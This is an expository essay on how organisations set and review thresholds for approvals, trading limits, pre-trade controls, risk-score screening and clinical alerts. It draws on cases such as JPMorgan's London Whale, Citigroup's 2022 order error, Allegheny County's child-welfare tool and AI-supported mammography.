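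The law excludes some thresholds from inflation adjustment, including one in a 1965 act that sets wage rules for service contracts above $2,500. Prices have risen about tenfold since then, so the threshold has fallen by roughly 90% in real terms without anyone deciding to lower it. GAO, Congress's auditor, warned in *Should Small Purchases Be Exempt From Complying With Social and Economic Program* (1980) that inflation was making fixed dollar thresholds insignificant.

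There is little sign that anyone calculated the original limits. Congress created the micro-purchase authority in 1994, with a limit of $2,500. *The rise of the microconsultants* (Kelman, 2018) says the aim was to let agencies make very small purchases by card, without the time and cost of going through a contracting office. Kelman, who ran federal procurement policy during the reform, adds that agencies could already skip competitive bidding below $2,500, so Congress seems to have kept a familiar figure. The same act replaced a $25,000 limit on small purchases with the $100,000 simplified threshold. Saving paperwork is a reason to raise the limit, but it doesn't explain the choice of $100,000 over $60,000 or $200,000. According to an article on VoxEU, some legal experts later argued that little evidence supported giving officials so much more discretion.

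Molander (2014), in *Public Procurement in the European Union*, used a sample of Swedish government purchases to calculate the threshold above which the average gain from following procurement rules exceeds the average administrative cost. The result was €5,000 to €6,000.

### What approval costs and saves

The strongest evidence on removing an approver comes from an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan. Officers who buy supplies for government offices there cannot pay a vendor until the local branch of the Accountant General approves the paperwork, and the branch can keep asking for more documents. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned about 600 officers to four groups. The first group received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash to spend without prior approval, and for their other purchases the branch could demand only documents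 on a fixed list. The second group could earn bonuses for good value, the third had both the added autonomy and the bonuses, and the fourth continued as before. Auditors could still examine the cash spending after the year ended.

The researchers recorded about 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods, such as printer paper and cleaning products, in enough detail to compare prices for the same item. Autonomy lowered prices by 8% to 9% without changing what the officers bought. Bonuses alone lowered them by about 3%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Officers received the cash and the document list together, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the higher spending limit.

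Before the experiment, officers had little reason to look for low prices. Far more of them thought incomplete paperwork would seriously damage their careers than thought overpaying would.

The benefit of autonomy depended on how quickly the monitor approved purchases. Offices in Punjab lose any budget they haven't spent by the end of the year, so a monitor who delays approvals has power over them. Under faster monitors, who approved less than 22% of purchases in the last month of the year, autonomy had no effect on prices. Under the slowest monitors, autonomy lowered prices by up to 20%. Bandiera and colleagues had not planned this comparison before the experiment, so it is less reliable than the average result.

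Carril studied the increase in the US simplified acquisition threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of fiscal year 2011. As a result, agencies signed an estimated 4,095 more contracts a year and spent $526 million more, an 8.7% increase in spending on contracts between $50,000 and $300,000. For the contracts that no longer needed the full procedure, the average cost overrun fell by about $2,800, or 32%, and the average delay by 5.7 days, or 7%. These figures don't measure the quality of the product, but in a sample of federal IT projects, contracts with smaller overruns and delays tended to belong to projects that officials rated higher.

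Many contracts clustered just below the threshold, and Carril used the size of this cluster to estimate how much buyers and sellers would give up to avoid the full procedure. The estimate averages $12,800 per contract, which is more than a third of the value of a typical contract between $25,000 and $50,000 but a negligible part of one worth $5 million. The possible overpayment grows with the size of the contract, so the full procedure is worth its cost only above some amount, as in the cost rule for reviews.

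In Carril's model, that amount is about $345,000 in 2019 dollars, or roughly $430,000 at 2025 prices, so by this estimate even the new $350,000 threshold is too low. However, the estimate extrapolates from contracts between $50,000 and $200,000 and assumes that a higher threshold would not lead more officials to abuse their discretion. It is also dozens of times higher than Molander's figure, but Molander asked when procurement rules are worth applying at all, while Carril asked when to move from light rules to heavy ones.

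Italian law requires buyers to hold an auction open to all bidders for public works above a certain value, but gives them more discretion to choose whom to invite below it. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2016), in *The effect of discretion on procurement performance*, compared works on either side of this threshold. With more discretion, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the results did not get worse and may have improved. Repeated wins can mean favoritism or that buyers return to contractors who do good work. Since the results did not get worse, widespread harmful favoritism is less likely, at least on the outcomes the study could observe.

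*Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization, Efficiency, and Rent-Seeking*, which covers purchases in Chile from 2019 to 2021, reports that giving officials more discretion made buying much faster and left prices stable on small contracts, but raised unit prices on larger ones. This supports having a threshold, with discretion below it and competition above.

### When the approver is the source of waste

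Approval can only save money if the approver is less wasteful than the person spending it. Bandiera and colleagues show this with a simple model in which buyers and approvers are each either good or bad. A bad one may be corrupt or just slow, since suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for payment. The researchers illustrate the model with these prices for an item that costs at least 100:

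| | No approver | Good approver | Bad approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good buyer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad buyer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good approver lowers a bad buyer's price by 10 and leaves a good buyer's price unchanged. A bad approver raises a good buyer's price by 35 and a bad buyer's by 15. If half of the buyers are bad, the average price without approval is 111.5, and requiring approval lowers it only if fewer than one in six approvers are bad. Even if every buyer is bad, approval lowers the average price only if fewer than 40% of approvers are bad.

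The percentages depend on prices the researchers chose for illustration, but the asymmetry is plausible. If slow approvals make suppliers raise their prices, an accounts office that counts only the approver's time as the cost of a review will set its threshold too low.

These differences could explain why studies from different countries disagree. Carril estimates that 82% of US contracting officers act in the government's interest, which leaves little waste for strict rules to prevent. He also cites research from Hungary that found discretion made outcomes worse. A company can check its own records for the same differences by comparing prices and delays under different approvers and counting how often each approver changes a purchase. If an approver takes three weeks and changes nothing, raising the threshold is probably safe, unless the prospect of review keeps buyers honest.

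### The 5% rule in auditing

When auditors find an error in a company's accounts, they have to decide whether it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. By convention, they often treat an error of less than 5% of the affected item, such as net income, as immaterial unless it involves something egregious, such as theft by senior managers.

In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, accepted this 5% rule as a first step but wrote that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal SEC rule. According to the SEC, it followed complaints that companies were using supposedly immaterial adjustments to manage their reported earnings.

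The staff listed several ways an error below 5% can matter. It can turn a loss into a profit, keep a company within the terms of a loan, trigger a manager's bonus or hide an illegal payment. If analysts expect earnings of 50 cents a share and a company that earned 48 cents reports 50, the error is only about 4%, but it conceals that the company fell short of expectations. The staff also thought investors would care if managers deliberately misstated earnings by just under the threshold.

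The US body that sets accounting standards considered numeric guidelines for materiality in 1980 but rejected them because it believed no general standard could capture everything an experienced person would consider. In practice, companies don't treat 5% of earnings as a firm upper limit for immaterial errors either. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examined companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. In most cases, managers judged the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin.

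## Limits on trading desks and automated orders

Unlike a company approving a $20,000 purchase, a bank often doesn't know roughly what it can lose on a trade, because a derivative that costs nothing to enter can later lose millions. Banks therefore limit how much a position might lose as well as its size. They usually measure the potential loss with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a desk should exceed on only a small share of days, commonly 5% or 1%.

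One way to calculate VaR is to take today's positions and work out what they would have gained or lost on each of the last 100 trading days. Suppose the six largest losses are $9.0 million, $6.1 million, $4.8 million, $4.2 million, $3.9 million and $3.5 million. The loss exceeds $3.5 million on five of the 100 days, so the desk's one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $3.5 million. If markets keep behaving as they did, the desk should lose more than this about once a month.

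VaR doesn't measure how large losses could be on the days that exceed it. If the largest loss in the example were $900 million instead of $9 million, VaR would still be $3.5 million. VaR also depends on which days are in the sample. It is low after a calm period, so a desk can build up larger positions under the same limit just before markets turn. Banks check VaR by counting the days when losses exceed it, and the Basel capital rules sort these counts into zones. Banks also add limits based on stress tests, which estimate the loss in a crisis.

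### From risk appetite to a trader's limit

A bank's board sets its risk appetite, the amount of loss it will accept in pursuit of profit. Suppose the board limits annual value at risk (VaR) to $160 million, meaning it wants to be 95% confident that trading will not lose more than that in a year. If daily results are independent, VaR grows with the square root of time, so VaR for a year of 250 trading days is about 15.8 times the daily VaR. The daily VaR limit for the whole bank is then about $10 million.

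The bank then divides this limit among its desks. If the results of four desks are unrelated, each could have a limit of $5 million, because their combined VaR would be $10 million rather than $20 million. In a crisis, however, desks that normally have little in common may lose money together, and their true combined VaR then approaches $20 million. Each desk head divides the desk's limit among its traders, usually in quantities they can check before a trade, such as position size or the loss from a small rise in interest rates.

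As in a spending matrix, larger excesses usually need more senior approval. A risk manager outside the desk can approve a small, temporary excess, while the chief risk officer, the chief executive or the board decides on larger ones. The reviewer can order the desk to cut its position or give it a higher limit with an expiry date. Unlike a spender, a desk can exceed its limit without trading, because a volatile market raises the VaR of positions it already holds. Forcing the desk to sell at that moment may be the most expensive response, so it makes sense to leave the reviewer some discretion.

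### JPMorgan and the "London Whale"

In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The value of these contracts depends on how likely it seems that companies will default on their debts. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the office's traders in London tripled the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year. Their positions were so large that other market participants nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale.

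The bank had a VaR limit of $125 million across all its businesses. In January the portfolio pushed the bank over this limit for four days in a row. The chief executive and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million until the end of the month. Before the increase expired, the investment office switched to a new VaR model it had developed. The office's measured VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and made room for more trading.

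The new model depended on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula, meant to measure how much a rate had changed, should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the correct result is 2/5, or 40%, but the formula gave 2/10, or 20%. The bank's own inquiry concluded that the error had probably lowered VaR, but couldn't establish by how much. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

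A limit's effect depends on how the bank measures risk, because halving the measured risk of every position has the same effect as doubling the limit. JPMorgan required its chief executive to approve a 12% increase in the bank's limit, but a model change with a much larger effect went through a technical review, while the office that benefited pressed for a quick decision. A bank could prevent this by calculating value at risk with both the old and new models for a while, and requiring whoever approves limit increases to approve any model change that lowers the result substantially.

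Bad measurement was only part of the problem. The office also had limits on its sensitivity to credit markets, its losses under stress and its actual losses. The Senate subcommittee found that the office breached its limits and advisory levels more than 330 times between January and April. One measure of sensitivity eventually exceeded its limit by more than 1,000%. Managers received reports of these breaches and mostly ignored them or raised the limits. In February another of the bank's risk measures indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, and a risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The result was close to the eventual loss partly by coincidence, since the measure estimated an extreme outcome and not a likely one, but the bank should still have investigated an estimate that large.

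The JPMorgan traders also hid $660 million in losses by valuing their positions at favorable prices, which weakened any limit based on reported losses. In 2013, US and British regulators fined the bank about $1 billion in total.

### Checks on single orders

VaR limits apply to everything a desk holds, and a bank may calculate VaR only once a day, which is too slow to stop a typing mistake or a faulty program that sends thousands of orders a minute. Trading firms therefore also run pre-trade controls, which test each order before it reaches an exchange. The figures in this table are illustrative.

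| Control | What it is meant to catch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value or volume | A trader types too many zeros | Block orders above $10 million |
| Price band, or collar | An order far from the market price | Block purchases more than 5% above the last price |
| Message limit | Software sends orders too fast | Stop after 100 messages a second |
| Repeat limit | A strategy runs again and again | Disable it after 500 runs until a person restarts it |

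A kill switch cancels all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once, but the firm still has to decide what should trigger it.

Desk limits and order limits catch different problems. An order can be small enough to pass every check and still take a desk over its VaR limit, because the desk already holds a large position. A mistaken order may barely change the bank's VaR but move the price of a thinly traded share. JPMorgan's traders built their position deliberately over several months, so a cap on single orders would probably not have stopped them.

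In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (2010), covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. Brokers must set credit or capital thresholds in advance to cap total exposure from each customer and from their own trading. They must also reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. With few exceptions, brokers must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, and their chief executives must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

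The EU standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, is more specific about the types of control. It requires firms to have a kill switch and to apply price collars, maximum order values and the other checks in the table to all financial instruments. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and its version, *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires firms to stop "uncommonly large" orders.

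Neither rule gives a dollar or euro figure, so each firm must decide what counts as "appropriate" or "uncommonly large". A single legal figure would not suit every share, because a $50 million order is routine in some and enormous in others. But a firm choosing its own number has little reason to count the losses it causes to others. In May 2022, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of Citigroup's mistaken basket starting to trade. Investors who sold during those minutes may have lost money that was not part of Citigroup's $48 million loss. Under the cost rule, leaving such losses out of L sets the threshold too high for the market as a whole, even if it suits the firm.

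### How the Citigroup order got through

After entering 58 million as index units instead of dollars, the trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. The system calculated this value by multiplying the number of units by the previous day's index price, about $7,684, but the price feed was down. According to the FCA, the system used a default price of −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see for a sale of $58 million. Here too, the measurement failed before the limit did. A system that cannot calculate the measured quantity should probably block the order, since it cannot check the order against the limit.

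The next screen listed the 711 alerts, and the trader overrode all the soft ones at once. The table shows what happened to the 349 orders in the basket.

| Outcome | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

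Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares largely because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day. With a faster algorithm, the same controls might have allowed a much larger loss.

Citigroup had controls that compared the size of an order with the average number of shares traded in a day. It applied a hard block at 95% of this average to orders that went straight to an exchange, but only a soft warning at 30% to orders that went through its algorithms, including this basket. The FCA found that the 95% block would have cancelled every order in the basket. A limit relative to daily trading adjusts to each share, so it can be strict for a small company without obstructing ordinary trades in a large one.

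Traders were used to dismissing the warnings. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a similar pop-up and sent a basket with the wrong price limits. According to the PRA, the trader told the bank that this pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Earlier that year, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. A soft warning gives very little protection if it often appears on sound orders and nobody asks traders why they override it, because they begin to click through it routinely, as people do with alerts in other fields.

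Better design would have helped, but perhaps not enough. After the 711 alerts, the trader still clicked "OK" on a separate confirmation box that correctly gave the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, a figure visible without scrolling.

Citigroup's monitoring staff didn't stop the orders either. Their screens showed 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds, all from one trader. A separate risk team received only 8 of 234 alerts about suspended orders because its software filtered out the rest. The team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The trader had found the mistake by chance, while checking a junior colleague's booking in the system that measures the desk's exposure. The system showed a rapidly growing bet of $800 million on falling prices, when the trader expected one of about $1.1 billion on rising prices.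 So a measure of total exposure revealed an error that had passed all the checks on single orders.

The PRA described other problems with limits at the bank between 2018 and 2022. In just over a year, traders on another desk changed the maximum value in their price-quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but a limit that traders can change themselves is effectively a soft one. In May 2021, a software bug switched off a check for duplicate orders, and the system generated more than a million orders in one share at about 600 a second. The bank's monitoring didn't pick up anything unusual because it relied on alerts from the check that was off. A lack of alerts can therefore mean either that no orders exceeded the limit or that the limit has stopped working, and a firm needs to send test orders to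 find out which.

The PRA fined Citigroup £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The £61.6 million total exceeded the trading loss, although the fines also covered the other failings. A bank that estimates the cost of such an error from trading losses alone will therefore underestimate it.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and that most adjusted them to the type of algorithm and the asset. The weaknesses were mostly in governance. Some firms had not documented who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required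 two of the firms to provide attestations, which are formal commitments to make improvements.

The FCA's findings are reassuring about whether controls exist, but less so about whether the limits are set correctly. The FCA started from the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, then requested data and held meetings on selected areas. It did not publish any limits or how often orders exceeded them. The ten firms are also a small sample and may not resemble a large bank with many connected systems. Citigroup had dozens of controls too, but tested them one system at a time and never followed an order through all of them.

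After the May 2022 crash in Nordic share prices, which coincided with Citigroup's mistaken orders, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls across the EU. Most firms had them, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

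ESMA responded in February 2026 with a non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA still leaves the numbers to each firm, but expects the firm to document, with quantitative data, how it chose them. Trading, risk management and compliance staff should set the limits together. The firm should count how often each limit is triggered and use those counts when it revises the limits.

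Several recommendations address the weaknesses in the Citigroup case. A limit that a trader or the trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders must not get around a hard block by splitting an order. Firms should apply limits to both the original order and the pieces an algorithm makes from it, and check the running total in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. Repeated soft warnings should alert the monitoring staff. ESMA also recommends making traders actively dismiss a warning, such as by re-entering the order's details. This would work best if the trader had to enter a figure that was not already on the screen, such as the order's value in dollars. Someone who typed 58 million into the wrong field might do so twice, but would probably notice the mistake when asked to type "444 billion dollars".

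Counting how often each limit is triggered will help firms find warnings that fire too often, but it won't show where a limit should be. A hard block that has never fired may be set correctly, well above any normal order, or so high that it would miss most mistakes. Citigroup's $2 billion limit could have looked fine by this measure until May 2022. A firm would learn more by also recording which orders sent despite a warning turned out to be errors, and by checking how many past mistakes a lower limit would have stopped.

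## Score thresholds in automated screening and what reviewers do with flagged cases

Child protection agencies, screening clinics and bank compliance teams receive far more cases than they can examine closely, so they use a risk score to choose which ones go to a reviewer. A score has no natural unit such as dollars or shares, so an organization has to learn what a threshold means by counting how many past cases would have exceeded it and how many of those mattered.

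### Choosing a setting

Since 2016, the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of possible neglect from 1 to 20 using county records. A high score means a high estimated risk that a child will enter foster care within two years. Staff use the score to decide whether to investigate.

Allegheny County sorted past reports into four risk classes. The table compares three possible threshold settings, using figures from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Sensitivity here is the share of reports above the threshold among those followed by foster care within two years.

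| Classes investigated | Investigations per 1,000 reports | Sensitivity | False alarms per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest only | 240 | 57% | 186 |
| Highest and high | 510 | 83% | 432 |
| Highest, high and medium | 790 | 96% | 700 |

The last column counts every investigation without a later placement as a false alarm. Some of those investigations probably helped a family in other ways, so the column overstates how many were wasted.

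Agencies usually pick a setting in one of three ways. One is to fix a target detection rate. An agency that wants to find at least 80% of these cases needs the second setting. A target is easy to explain to the public, but it doesn't reflect how quickly the number of investigations grows as the detection rate rises. Raising the rate from 83% to 96% takes 280 more investigations.

Another way to choose a threshold is to start from how many cases staff can investigate. The county investigated 47% of reports before it had the tool, so the second setting roughly matches its capacity. The third would require about two-thirds more investigations.

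The third is a calculation of how many investigations each extra class requires per case found. The high class adds 270 investigations and finds 24 more cases, or one for every 11 investigations. The medium class finds one for every 23. The second setting is therefore right if finding one child in danger is worth more than 11 investigations but less than 23. These figures assume that investigators recognize every child in danger. If they recognize only half, both figures double.

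A better score helps more than any of these choices. The county also tried a simple rule that flagged a report if the family had at least two others in the past year. The rule flagged 21% of reports, and 15% of those led to foster care. Of the same number of reports with the highest model scores, 27% led to foster care.

### Second readers in mammography

In Sweden's breast screening program, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could be used to decide which examinations need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives the rule for the AI group: one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also used the software to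 help detect cancers.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Standard screening uses two readings per woman, so a 44% cut leaves about 1.12, which suggests that about one examination in eight went to a second reader. False alarms did not increase noticeably. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% both with and without AI support.

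These results did not show whether the single readers were missing cancers that a second reader would have found. The best evidence comes from interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors then diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rate more than 20% above the standard one. At 95% confidence, the results rule out an increase of more than 18%, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. Its lower rate may be due to chance.

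Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 that screening found, because interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

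MASAI tested the threshold and the detection support together, so it can't show that 10 is the right threshold. The support may have made the single readers better, and the same threshold without it might have produced worse results.

The meaning of a 10 also depends on the software version. In Norwegian screening data, 87.1% of screen-detected cancers scored 10 with the version MASAI used, compared with 93.5% with a newer one. A clinic that installs the update therefore changes which women get a second reader even if it keeps the same threshold, much as JPMorgan's new risk model loosened a limit whose stated value hadn't changed. About 45% of interval cancers, which are hard to detect, scored 10 with either version, so more than half of them would have had only one reader under the MASAI rule.

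The ScreenTrustCAD study used an AI score to send additional examinations for review. Two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an examination above a preset score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This saves no reading time, but it can catch a cancer that both radiologists missed, and it did better than conventional reading.

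### Default investigations in Allegheny County

In Allegheny, reports with the highest scores are screened in by default, though people may override this. When the tool started, a foster care score of 18 or more for any child put the report in the highest class, which the county called "mandatory screen-in". The county designed this threshold to capture as many as possible of the children involved in a death or near-death from abuse. Staffing presumably limited the threshold too, since that aim alone would put every report above it. The threshold captured 60 of 123 reports involving these children. The incident happened more than 50 days after the report in only 18 reports in the sample, so the county was testing its threshold mostly on incidents that an investigation could not have prevented.

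The rules have since changed. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes two protocols that set a default decision. Under the "high-risk protocol," the software defaults to investigating when the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16. Under the "low-risk protocol," it defaults to closing the report when the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7. Supervisors can override either default and do so regularly. When neither protocol applies, staff see the score and decide for themselves. Investigators never see the score, so it can't influence their findings in the home.

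For more than a year after the launch, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and show staff incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the correct ones. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, even though overriding a flag required a supervisor's approval.

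Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The county opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others. This difference suggests that staff were recognizing real need, whereas their agreement with the corrected score could have been a coincidence of two similar methods.

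De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons. Staff could still look up the family's records, which were correct, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced hotline workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions without them. The county's catch rate could therefore fall as experienced staff leave, even if the software stays the same.

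The default shifted decisions. The investigation rate for cases that belonged above the threshold rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. Whether the extra investigations were the right ones is less clear. The share of investigations that led to a new case for services rose from 18% to 21% in the first period. It fell by 8 percentage points after a later version of the tool came into use, though Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) notes that other policy changes may explain at least part of the fall.

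*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that supervisors overrode the mandatory flag for 21.0% of children. This is well below the 34% that De-Arteaga's figures imply, partly because Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores and a longer period.

Cheng and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every score of 15 or more. It would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 points. The actual gap, with staff deciding, was 9 points. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, recalculated the gaps as 17.9 and 7.1 points, which supports the original finding. The tool alone was right more often than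 staff in the first analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but less often in the second (48.4% against 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

The more practical comparison is between staff with the tool and staff without it, because the county never planned full automation. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) estimates that the tool narrowed an 11-point gap in investigation rates by about 3 points, mostly among the high-risk reports that the default covers. It also reports fewer missed cases and false alarms for both groups. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because two of the three authors helped develop the tool and the gap hardly changed in Stapleton's corrected data when the tool was introduced (7.8 points before, 7.1 after).

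A score may influence decisions less when it has no default action attached. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they noticed only very high or low scores. When a score contradicted their view, they usually kept their view, saying that the model relied too much on history and lacked context. But *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in Colorado, found that giving workers the score alone reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Having the score also reduced hospitalizations of children for injuries, perhaps because it freed workers to concentrate on the allegation itself.

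### Alerts in transaction monitoring

Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and they use software to select transactions for analysts to examine. A typical rule raises an alert when a customer's cash deposits over 30 days exceed some amount. The bank first divides customers into groups, since $40,000 in cash is ordinary for a supermarket but unusual for a student. It then sets the threshold near the top of each group's normal range, perhaps at the level that 95% of customers stay below.

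Analysts next adjust the threshold by investigating a sample of alerts. Suppose they find one case worth reporting in 200 alerts from shops that deposited between $40,000 and $50,000, and 12 in 200 alerts from shops that deposited between $50,000 and $60,000. The bank may raise the threshold to $50,000. To learn whether the original $40,000 threshold was too high, it would also have to sample deposits that raised no alert.

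The weakness of this method is that it flags unusual deposits, most of which are innocent. If the threshold is the level that 95% of shops stay below, 5% of shops will exceed it even in a town without any money laundering.

Few alerts lead to a suspicious activity report. In a 2018 survey of 19 US banks, the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, counted about 16 million alerts and 640,000 reports in a year, or one report for every 25 alerts. The share of alerts that contribute to a report is probably somewhat higher than one in 25, because one report can draw on several alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. That figure may be too low, because investigators can use a report without telling the bank, and the institute has a reason to stress such numbers because it wants lighter rules. Still, analysts at these banks evidently spend most of their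 day closing alerts that don't lead to a report.

A bank has little reason to raise its thresholds. Regulators may fine it heavily for failing to report a criminal customer, but an unnecessary alert takes only some of an analyst's time. The bank also rarely learns whether a report was right, so it can't easily calculate either the sensitivity of its screening or its analysts' catch rate.

### Overrides and catch rates

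Hospitals have some of the longest records of how people respond to warnings. Their prescribing software alerts doctors to drug interactions, allergies and other dangers, and doctors override most of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* puts the share at 49% to 96%. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a median of 87% for drug interaction alerts alone. At two large medical centers, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*.

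Doctors are right to override false alarms, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they are careless. Suppose 80 of 1,000 alerts matter, and doctors override 900. If the 100 alerts they accept include 60 of the important ones, they catch 75% of what matters. If they accept 100 alerts at random, they catch about 10%. The override rate is 90% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires someone to judge whether each override was appropriate. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) set out to review studies that made this judgment.

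Doctors do respond to more selective alerts. One hospital system warned prescribers only when a patient's genes affected how the body handles certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. Emergency doctors overrode 4% and rheumatologists 57%. When the patient had taken such a drug before, prescribers overrode 60%. Some of those overrides were probably sound, since the alert doesn't account for a patient having tolerated a drug for years.

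Researchers explain alert fatigue in two ways. One is overload, in which a doctor has too much information and too little time to sort it. The other is desensitization, in which repeated exposure to the same alert makes people stop responding to it. An overloaded reviewer needs fewer cases or more time, while a desensitized one needs fewer repetitions of the same false alarm. Hiring more reviewers won't help much with desensitization if each of them keeps seeing that alarm.

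### When errors become rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, a task similar to checking X-rays of airport bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

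Later studies found that professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms that showed cancer to a clinic's ordinary screening work over several months, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half of the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. An earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) suggested that rarity makes people less willing to say they have seen a target, rather than simply lazier, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

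This matters for any organization whose automated system is improving, because the cases it escalates will contain fewer errors. The table applies the 2005 miss rates to a reviewer who reads 1,000 escalated cases.

| Errors among the cases | Errors caught | Errors missed | Cases read per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 465 | 35 | 2 |
| 100 | 84 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 143 |

The better system is still safer, because the reviewer misses fewer errors in total despite missing a larger share of them. But the number of missed errors falls more slowly than the number the system makes. Between the second and third rows, the system's errors fall to a tenth of their earlier number, while those that get past the reviewer fall only to almost a fifth.

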